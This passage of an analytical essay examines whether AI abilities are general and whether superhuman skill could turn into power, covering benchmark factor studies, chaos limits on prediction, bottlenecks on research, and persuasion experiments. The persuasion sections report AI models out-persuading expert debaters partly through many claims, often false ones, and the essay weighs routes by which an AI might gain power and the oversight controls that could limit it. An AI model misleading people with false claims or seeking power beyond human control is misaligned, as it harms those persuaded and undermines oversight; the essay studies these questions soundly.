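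Recent studies have found such a component in language models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a public leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, dated July 2026. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also used scores from that company, so the two studies aren't independent. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores from 2019 to 2025.

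| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variation in the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |

Krakauer notes that in people the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance. Language models' abilities therefore look even more unified than people's.

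But part of this unity comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged five to fifteen, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because older children have more of both, though neither causes the other. A model from 2025 similarly beats one from 2020 at nearly everything. When Krakauer adjusted each score for the model's release date, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Zhu made the same adjustment, and the first factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though with so few models the true change could be anywhere from a small rise to a drop of more than 30 points. A strong common factor probably remains among models of the same age.

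Krakauer also argues that the common factor has started to break up since reasoning models arrived. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92 per cent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent for those released from September 2024. The second figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence.

Zhu's prediction test is more informative about what a single factor leaves out. He hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict the models' scores on it from their scores on the others. For four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, the average of the other scores explained 77 per cent of the variation, and a summary with three factors explained 81 per cent. Three factors did slightly better with the statistical methods that predicted best, but the average did better with some others.

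These studies also include only general-purpose models. AlphaZero can't answer a science question, so it has no row in the table. A leaderboard that included every chess engine, translation program and protein predictor would show much less unity.

### Rising together at different heights

A high correlation between skills means that they improve together, but it doesn't measure how good any of them is. Suppose a good human scores 60 in both mathematics and some other skill, while three successive models score 20, 50 and 90 in mathematics and 1, 2 and 3.3 in the other. The two sets of scores are almost perfectly correlated, yet the last model is far above the human in mathematics and far below in the other skill. So even if the first component explained 100 per cent of the variance in scores, a model could still have what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence.

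The same limitation affects the Epoch Capabilities Index, a popular single score for AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from about 40 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that the calculation estimates the models and the benchmarks together. A model gets a high score for doing well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. The expected result follows an S-shaped curve:

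expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a single capability score for all benchmarks, while each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score 12 per cent, one at 150 should score 50 per cent and one at 170 should score 88 per cent. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

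Epoch AI's index assumes a single broad capability, and Epoch compares it with an IQ test in this respect. If one model scores 80 per cent on a mathematics benchmark and 20 per cent on an equally difficult programming benchmark, and another model does the reverse, the index would rate them equally and predict 50 per cent for each model on both benchmarks. It would treat the differences from 50 per cent as error. Epoch acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. How well the index's curve fits the benchmark scores is evidence about whether skills go together. The calculation produces a single number whether or not they do, so a rising index is not evidence of this.

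Once people are added to the index, a single scale can't rank both people and models correctly, because most people do almost perfectly on some abstract puzzles and close to chance on hard science questions, while many models do the opposite. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore gives every model and every group of people four scores, which predict held-out results much better than the single scale does.

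By its estimates, the best models had passed every human group, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge and reasoning by late August 2026. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best model scored 94.6 per cent and experts in the field scored 81.2 per cent. The best models were about level with a skilled generalist at long practical tasks, and still below the experts on abstract puzzles. The data are thin. Only 6 per cent of the possible test results exist, and four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The lead in science also reflects broad recall across a field more than an ability to do research. Still, the raw scores show clearly enough that the models' abilities are uneven, which a single index hides.

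### One ability, or more training in everything?

Benchmark scores rise together, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that could explain this. The scores would look much the same in both. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

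Zhu reports that when another researcher, Ryan Kearns, removed the effect of model size, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. This doesn't settle why the benchmarks correlate. Larger models may be better at everything because they have more of one general capacity, but developers also train them on more mathematics, programs and everything else. Adjusting for release date has the same problem, since a newer model may have both a better design and more varied training.

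The first component captured about half the variation in Epoch AI's data. The next component favoured models that were good at long practical tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and a colleague recognised these as Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on programming, and its models hadn't become equally good at mathematics as a side effect. Epoch AI considers this slight evidence for the contingent world. The chess ratings are stronger evidence for it, because GPT-5.5 lost a skill that earlier and later models in the same line had.

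A better test is to train a model on one subject and see whether its performance on other subjects changes. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested models with extra training in mathematics on other kinds of reasoning, such as programming, science questions and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions.

The result depended on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions and gets a reward when the answer is right. Models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning carried much more of their improvement over to other tasks, whatever their size or design. Models trained by imitation often became worse at tasks outside mathematics, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

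Neither world fully describes these models. Practice in mathematics helps them with planning, which wouldn't happen in a purely contingent world, but at least one effective way of teaching them mathematics damages their ability to hold a conversation, which wouldn't happen in a purely deep one. The results of Kolasani and colleagues also suggest some transfer, since reasoning models did far better at chess than the rest. But their developers may have included chess in the training, and much of the advantage came from following instructions.

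Transfer between mathematics and programming is also the easiest to expect, because both benefit from careful step-by-step reasoning and have answers that a computer can check. Such transfer gives much less reason to expect that training a model on mathematics would make it persuasive. An ideal experiment would measure transfer to a subject absent from the model's training, but, as Epoch AI observes, outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

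### GPT-6 Astra in the autumn of 2026

The best case for the accumulation step is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that this one model leads in using computers, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. It also reports a score of 98 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which consists of exceptionally hard mathematics problems. According to Vellum, the exact figure in the company's table is 97.6 per cent, compared with 87.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so the comparison isn't entirely neutral.

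OpenAI also says that Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. If mathematicians had tried and failed to solve them, this is better evidence of a superhuman skill than any test score, though the word "helped" leaves it unclear how much of the work Astra did.

A company's claim that a general model did this is also weaker evidence for general ability than it sounds. We learn from it that one product has this skill along with many others, but not how much special training went into the product. Similarly, o3's success with photographs might have come partly from training on similar tasks.

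ARC-AGI-3 is more useful here because it tries to measure learning. A model has to explore unfamiliar games without instructions, work out the rules and the goal, and plan its moves. No leading model scored above 1 per cent when the benchmark came out (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Astra scored 62.7 per cent or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test.

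The lower score comes from a standard harness used for every company's models. The higher one comes from a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can build on earlier work, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models, but the other may give a better idea of what a complete system can do, since human players also remember their earlier thinking. The 37-point difference shows how much of a skill can depend on the software around a model.

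Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. ARC Prize also observed that it turned each strange environment into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of what was happening. Of these results, this one is the closest to Viliam's copying ability, because the skill is learning new skills. But the games are small, and beating the median tester is far from a magical-seeming ability.

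The same model has ordinary weaknesses too:

- **Chess.** Its rating of 1996 on Lichess corresponds to an official rating of about 1760, well below expert level.
- **Admitting ignorance.** Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51 per cent, down from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate counts how often a model gives a false answer to a question it can't answer correctly, when it could have said that it didn't know.
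- **Difficult questions with tools.** On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of expert questions, noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 57.2 per cent, compared with 65.0 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1.
- **New security flaws.** noze also reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of breaking into software, but 39.0 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months.

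The last pair of figures gives the most reason to doubt that a perfect score shows mastery. The newer flaws may be harder, but a model may also do better on older ones because its training data included them or very similar ones.

Even the claim that Astra is the most capable model overall depends on how one weights the scores. Willison (2026) noted that Astra was five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index when it was released. Less than a week later, after revising the index, Artificial Analysis gave the two models the same score.

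### How much of the accumulation step already holds

There is considerable support for the first half of the accumulation step, that one system can have many skills at once. By late 2026 a single general model can combine mathematics at or beyond the level of specialists, broader knowledge of scientific facts than any expert, and professional-level programming. GeoGuesser Bench showed that general models also come close to the best humans at locating photographs. Their results in persuasion fall under the question of power. There is now a machine with at least two or three abilities that an observer in 2020 would have called impossible.

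The second half, that the skills would all be stronger than any human's, does not hold yet. At chess, the best general models play like good amateurs unless they use an engine. Their progress suggests that this gap could close, and it would probably close quickly if a developer trained for it. But the gap's existence shows that a model can become superhuman at mathematics without becoming superhuman at chess.

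General ability and separate training both contribute to the breadth of AI systems' skills, though nobody has measured how much each matters. The transfer from mathematics and the results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that some skill comes from general ability, while the chess ratings and the damage from imitation training suggest that skills also depend on their own training.

What to expect next depends on whether the world is mostly contingent or mostly deep. Epoch AI sees no obvious limit to training models on everything, but in a mostly contingent world someone has to pay for each improvement. Developers would then add superhuman skills where they have plenty of examples and an easy way to check the answers, and much more slowly elsewhere. People would usually have some warning, because they would have chosen what to train. In a mostly deep world, a model could become extremely good at something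 nobody had trained or tested, and its developers might learn about the skill only when the model used it.

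## Whether superhuman skill becomes power

Cole Wyeth considered whether superhuman skill would give him power. A camera and a chess engine already supply the skills of Wiltshire and Carlsen, who are examples from Expertium's post. Wyeth thought that secretly having those skills "wouldn't help me much", even if he used them to cheat in chess tournaments.

Strong chess engines give their owners little power, partly because anyone can download one for free, so having one is an advantage only where the rules forbid using one. Very little of what people want depends on chess anyway. Persuasion, strategy and invention are different, because money, votes and cooperation come from other people, and a new technology can change what everyone is able to do.

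There may also be a lot of room for better strategy. ChristianKl suggested that people mostly don't try to think their choices through. He expected that someone who described a complicated piece of business politics to a 2025 model and asked for smart, unconventional moves would already handle the situation much better than many people do, but he didn't test this. If he is right, even a modest amount of extra thought helps in ordinary life, but that doesn't show how much a vast amount would add.

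### How far ahead anyone can see

Planning depends on prediction, and some predictions are out of reach for any mind. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, begin with the mathematician Laplace, who imagined an intellect that knew the position of everything in nature and every force acting on it. For such an intellect, he wrote in 1814, nothing would be uncertain. Heninger and Johnson answer with chaos theory. In a chaotic system a small error in the starting measurements grows exponentially, so an approximate knowledge of the present soon gives no knowledge of the future:

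error after time t = initial error × exp(λt)

The constant λ (lambda) measures how fast errors grow. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size we can tolerate, and solving for that moment gives the horizon:

horizon = (1 ÷ λ) × ln(tolerance ÷ initial error)

The horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so better instruments extend it very slowly. Making them a thousand times as precise adds ln(1,000) ÷ λ, or about 6.9 ÷ λ, however precise they were before.

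Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days, that we can tolerate an error of 3.2 degrees, and that our thermometers are accurate to 0.1 degrees. The error reaches 3.2 degrees after five doublings, so the forecast is useful for ten days. (These numbers are invented, but Heninger and Johnson also put the real limit for weather at about ten days, after which simulations do worse than the historical averages for the place.) Thermometers a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast to about 30 days, and a million times more accurate to about 50. To forecast a particular day a year ahead, we would need thermometers about 10⁵³ times more accurate. Quantum uncertainty makes that impossible, however intelligent the forecaster is.

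Some statistics of a chaotic system stay predictable. We can easily estimate Oxford's average July rainfall, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a given day next July. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might be better than we are at finding such statistics, but add that in some systems the statistics drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

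Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though they don't always, and nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies tiny disturbances into different decisions. If it does, even a superintelligence couldn't always predict how a person would respond to what it said, which would make precise, long-term control of that person harder. Influencing a large group doesn't require predicting each person's response, since an advertiser can know that 3 per cent of people will click without knowing which ones.

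### Steering instead of forecasting

Defenders of the power step reply to Heninger and Johnson that intelligence is mainly about pushing events towards a goal, which can be done by looking a short way ahead, acting, then looking again and correcting. Good pinball players, for example, can't predict where the ball will be in 20 seconds, but they keep it in play by guiding it towards places where they will get another chance to hit it. In the weather example, someone who could measure and correct the system every two days would only ever have to deal with one doubling of the error.

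Instability can even help someone trying to control a system, because when small disturbances have large effects, a well-chosen small push can too. Sotala's superintelligence would work this way, reacting and relearning faster than its opponents without planning for every contingency.

The reply refutes the idea that limits on forecasting are limits on power, but steering has limits too. It requires continued contact. A system that sends one message and hears nothing back can only forecast, however intelligent it is, while one that talks to the same people every day can keep correcting its course. Other people also steer. A company's rivals, the police and ordinary cautious people all notice when things are going wrong and push back, and they may need much less intelligence to undo a change than it took to make it. Weather doesn't push back, so the comparison with pinball overstates the steerer's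 power wherever there are opponents.

### What the next decimal place is worth

Prediction may also lose its value before it reaches any physical limit. In one version of this argument, an insurer sells a policy that pays $1,000,000 if some misfortune happens, and clients will pay at most $100,000 for it. From each row of the table to the next, the insurer's uncertainty about a client falls to a tenth of what it was.

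| Confidence that the client won't claim | Expected payout | Expected profit | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $100,000 | $0 | |
| 99% | $10,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| 99.9% | $1,000 | $99,000 | $9,000 |
| 99.99% | $100 | $99,900 | $900 |
| 99.999% | $10 | $99,990 | $90 |

Each improvement is worth a tenth as much as the one before, and all future improvements together can't bring the profit above $100,000. If the same holds for most uses of prediction, a mind that predicts far better than we do would gain little from its extra skill.

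The example slightly overstates what the insurer could earn, because better knowledge doesn't make clients safer. If one applicant in ten will make a claim, an insurer with perfect foresight would turn that one away and earn $100,000 from each of the other nine. Its profit would still be capped, at an average of $90,000 per applicant.

But that ceiling exists because the insurer can never earn more than the premium, and many activities reward skill differently. A plan with a thousand steps that must all succeed works about once in 23,000 attempts if each step is 99 per cent reliable. At 99.9 per cent it works 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.99 per cent it works 90 per cent of the time. The second improvement raises the success rate more than the first, and returns shrink only after that. Long engineering projects and long programs are a little like this, although people can usually fix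 a failed step, which makes perfect reliability less valuable.

The argument doesn't apply to contests either. A candidate with 50.1 per cent of the vote wins the office outright, so the last fraction of a point can be worth more than all the others. The same is true of insurers if several compete for the same clients and the one with slightly better predictions can undercut the rest. In these contests the size of the prize depends on the gap between rivals, and a skill that everyone has bought gives nobody an advantage, as with chess engines. Inventors face no premium either. A chemist who finds one drug that works can earn far more than all the failures cost.

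The insurance argument shows that returns to better prediction can diminish sharply, but it gives no reason to think they usually do. It fits contests worst, and the uses of prediction that bring power over other people tend to be contests.

### What slows down a country of geniuses

Economists ask how much one more pilot would add to an air force. If there are no spare planes, the answer is nothing. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), proposes asking the same about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with this task, and how soon? *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive model based on his essay, lists the five things he expects to run short when intelligence is plentiful:

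- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells take days to grow, and experiments on people can take years.
- **Data.** Some problems need facts that nobody has collected.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are so tangled that it is hard to predict or change any part of them.
- **Human constraints.** People may resist a change, or the law may require their approval.
- **Physical law.** Nothing gets round this one.

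Such shortages can severely limit the gains from faster thinking. If a share x of a project's time goes to something other than thinking, even infinitely fast thinking can't speed the project up by more than a factor of 1 ÷ x. A project that spends a tenth of its time waiting for cells to grow can become at most ten times faster, and one that spends half its time waiting can become at most twice as fast.

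Amodei expects these limits to loosen with time. A clever enough researcher might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. Many discoveries are also independent of one another, so laboratories could pursue them in parallel even if each took as long as before. He guesses that powerful AI would make the most important discoveries in biology at least ten times as frequent and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years. He is very sceptical that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

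His evidence that biology is short of thinking is mostly historical. A few researchers make a large share of the big discoveries, often several each, which suggests skill more than luck. Some discoveries also came long after they became possible. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

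CRISPR is a good example, but we pick it out with hindsight. In 1990 it was one of many odd facts about bacteria. Researchers who make several discoveries may also have better laboratories, although Amodei says that the successful projects were often small and poorly funded. Delays like the one with CRISPR still show that existing knowledge can contain important things nobody has noticed, and a fast reader with a good memory should be well placed to find them.

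Amodei's geniuses would also depend heavily on people. He imagines an AI that works as a biologist, controlling laboratory robots or telling humans which experiments to run, as a professor tells graduate students. A professor can do that because a university has given her a laboratory, a budget and students. Amodei's forecast of rapid progress assumes that somebody gives the AI the same things.

### Intelligence and power

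Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their view of AI on this dependence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people who worry about superintelligence focus on intelligence when they should focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. They say humans owe their power more to tools than to raw intelligence, since our brains are much like those of people who lived before farming, yet we can do vastly more. They see AI as another tool, and deny that it is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who are using AI.

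In practice, they say, a system's power depends on what people let it do. They therefore recommend controls that don't rely on the system having good intentions, such as audits, monitoring, circuit breakers and giving each program only the access it needs. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Kapoor similarly said that even a capable system can't wield power without choices by people and institutions.

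The distinction between intelligence and power is sound, and Expertium's examples blur it, most obviously in Guzmán's case. But the distinction leaves two gaps.

If tools gave humans their power, then intelligence did too, indirectly, because people had to invent the tools. Using them also takes intelligence, and a mouse that found a rifle would gain nothing from it. Intelligence alone doesn't make an individual powerful, since many clever people are poor. But the link between intelligence and tools does suggest that a system that could invent and use tools better than we can would have a route to power, and that a lack of possessions would block it only temporarily.

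The other gap is in the claim about people using AI, which holds only as long as the people contribute something. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, uses the history of chess to suggest how their argument may hold up over time. For some years after Deep Blue, strong players with computers could outplay a computer on its own. Today's engines are so far ahead that a human partner has little to add. If the same happens in planning or research, "people acting with the help of AI" will mean people who approve the AI's decisions, and their approval will be useful only if they can tell a good decision from a bad one.

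The institutional choices Kapoor describes are a barrier to AI systems gaining power, but people can remove it. A firm has a reason to give a system more access if it benefits from doing so, and a stronger reason if its rivals already have. A system can therefore end up with power even though humans make the choice at every stage.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says events have falsified these predictions or soon will. There are now good measurements of how persuasive AI is.

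### AI against debate champions

Researchers at Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute compared AI models with increasingly skilled human persuaders in four experiments, which involved 6,923 members of the public and nearly 19,000 conversations (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the persuader was a person or a machine. They measured persuasion as the extra shift in ratings compared with participants who had chatted with a model about something non-political.

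The human debaters had many advantages. They chose the ten issues, had three weeks' notice and could win prizes of up to £1,000. After the first experiment, 43 of them came back for eight hours of training against the AI that had beaten them. They could see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view and what the AI would have written at any point.

| Human persuaders | Background | Average shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
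|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | The best tenth or so of 1,154 people in a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 of the same people | 9.7 | 4.1 |

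Coaching didn't improve the debaters by a statistically reliable amount. When the researchers estimated each persuader's effect separately, the best human's was 9.9 points and the AI's was 13.9.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children competed against Claude Opus 4.6, and at the end each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

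These results are superhuman by a fair standard, since the humans had expertise, preparation and a reason to try. But they cover only text chats between strangers who had signed up for paid surveys. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that negotiators, politicians or salespeople might do better than debaters, and that messages from a friend may be more persuasive than messages from a stranger. They also disabled pasting, so the humans couldn't use prepared answers.

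### Why the machines won

The AI wrote about 294 words per reply and began almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. In one condition, the researchers slowed the AI to the debaters' pace and asked it to write messages about as long as theirs. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

The extra words contained more claims. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while the slowed one made about 12. Across all the groups, human and machine, the average number of claims explained 89 per cent of the differences in persuasion. But there were only 13 groups and the study didn't directly control the number of claims, so this correlation doesn't prove that making more claims caused more persuasion. It didn't seem to matter much whether the claims were true. Participants mostly couldn't tell, and false claims were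 associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

An earlier set of experiments had pointed the same way. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people. They compared several possible sources of persuasive power:

- **Size.** A model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive.
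- **Later training.** Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.
- **Instructions.** Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points to the effect of telling it only to be persuasive. Instructions based on moral appeals, or on drawing out the other person's experiences, did worse than the plain instruction.
- **Personal information.** Knowing the participant's views or background added less than half a point on average.

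They also gave a small open model a helper that scored at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the most promising one. This raised its effect from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as a much larger commercial model. The most persuasive settings tended to be less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The falsehoods may have been a by-product of these settings, since telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

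These findings fit badly with the idea of a superintelligence that reads a person's character and finds the one sentence that will change their mind. The models won by saying a great deal quickly, which is closer to Bostrom's machine that merely thinks fast than to one that understands people more deeply. On the measured trend, a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only about 3 points, although new training methods could add more, and the trend can't be used to predict the effect of methods nobody has tried.

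Whether superhuman skill becomes power depends more on the skill's effect than on its source. A campaign's victory still counts, for example, if it won because its software typed faster.

### A hostile person in a few minutes

Expertium wrote that an AI might well turn a hostile person cooperative "within minutes, after a little chit-chat". The experiments support that timescale. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans.

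But opposing a policy is much milder than hostility. Someone who moved from 45 to 55 on the scale would count as a convert. In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive setup had an estimated effect of 26.5 points on people who initially disagreed. A shift that size would take a person from 10 to 36.5, still opposed. The participants also had no reason to resist. They were in a paid study, lost nothing by changing their answer, and had no colleagues to consult. A guard who knows that he is talking to an AI, knows its goal and has orders to refuse is in a very different position, as were Voss's bank robbers, who faced death or prison.

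The donations come closer to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about people acting against their own interests, because donors gave up money. But the amount was small and came from a bonus they had just received. Many people also think that giving to charity serves their own values, so the forecast is still mostly untested.

The effects also faded. Among participants from the first three experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new £1 gift after about four and a half months. The effects lasted better in the earlier experiments, where 36 to 42 per cent remained after one month. To have lasting influence, an AI would have to keep talking to people, and nobody has measured whether the effects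 of repeated conversations add up.

Averages can also hide the effect of many attempts. If an appeal works on one person in a hundred, and each response is independent, someone who approaches 300 people has a 95 per cent chance of persuading at least one. A weak persuader who can easily talk to many people is therefore dangerous where one success is enough. Requiring several people to agree has the opposite effect. If an appeal has a 10 per cent chance with each of three people, and all three must say yes, it works once in a thousand attempts. The real odds would be higher if the three talked to each other or shared the same weaknesses, but requiring them all to agree still gives far more protection than choosing one person with a strong will.

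### Powerful agents that already exist

John Huang, who compared AI with corporations and states, expects any superhuman AI to work for one of them first. It wouldn't need magic then, because it could use the corporation's money or the state's force.

The example of organisations suggests that superhuman ability does not lead straight to unlimited power. A drug company knows more chemistry than any single chemist, and it pursues goals for longer than a human lifetime. Yet no company has taken over the world. Rivals of similar strength, courts and customers all limit what a company can do, and its own employees may refuse orders or pursue their own interests.

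Davidmanheim and Viliam reply that organisations can't copy their best people or run them faster. This is a strong reply for work that consists of thinking and talking. It is weaker for surgery, where someone who made a thousand copies of a program with a surgeon's knowledge would immediately run into the shortages Amodei describes, because the copies would have no operating theatres.

The comparison also raises the question of who gains power. In the donation experiment, Claude raised money for Save the Children because the researchers told it to. Hackenburg and colleagues expect much of the benefit of persuasive AI to go to those who can pay for the best systems, such as large companies, campaigns and governments. If both sides of a contest use the same system, the advantage may pass to the firm that built it, which can decide what the system will and won't argue for. Cheap persuasion could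 also help small charities compete with large ones. In all these cases people gain power through a machine, which can be alarming even if the machine has no goals of its own.

Whether the machine itself could hold the power depends partly on how much an organisation still needs its staff. Today a company needs people to carry out a monstrous order, and those people can resign, go on strike or tell a newspaper. Each time software takes over a job, there is one fewer person who could do so.
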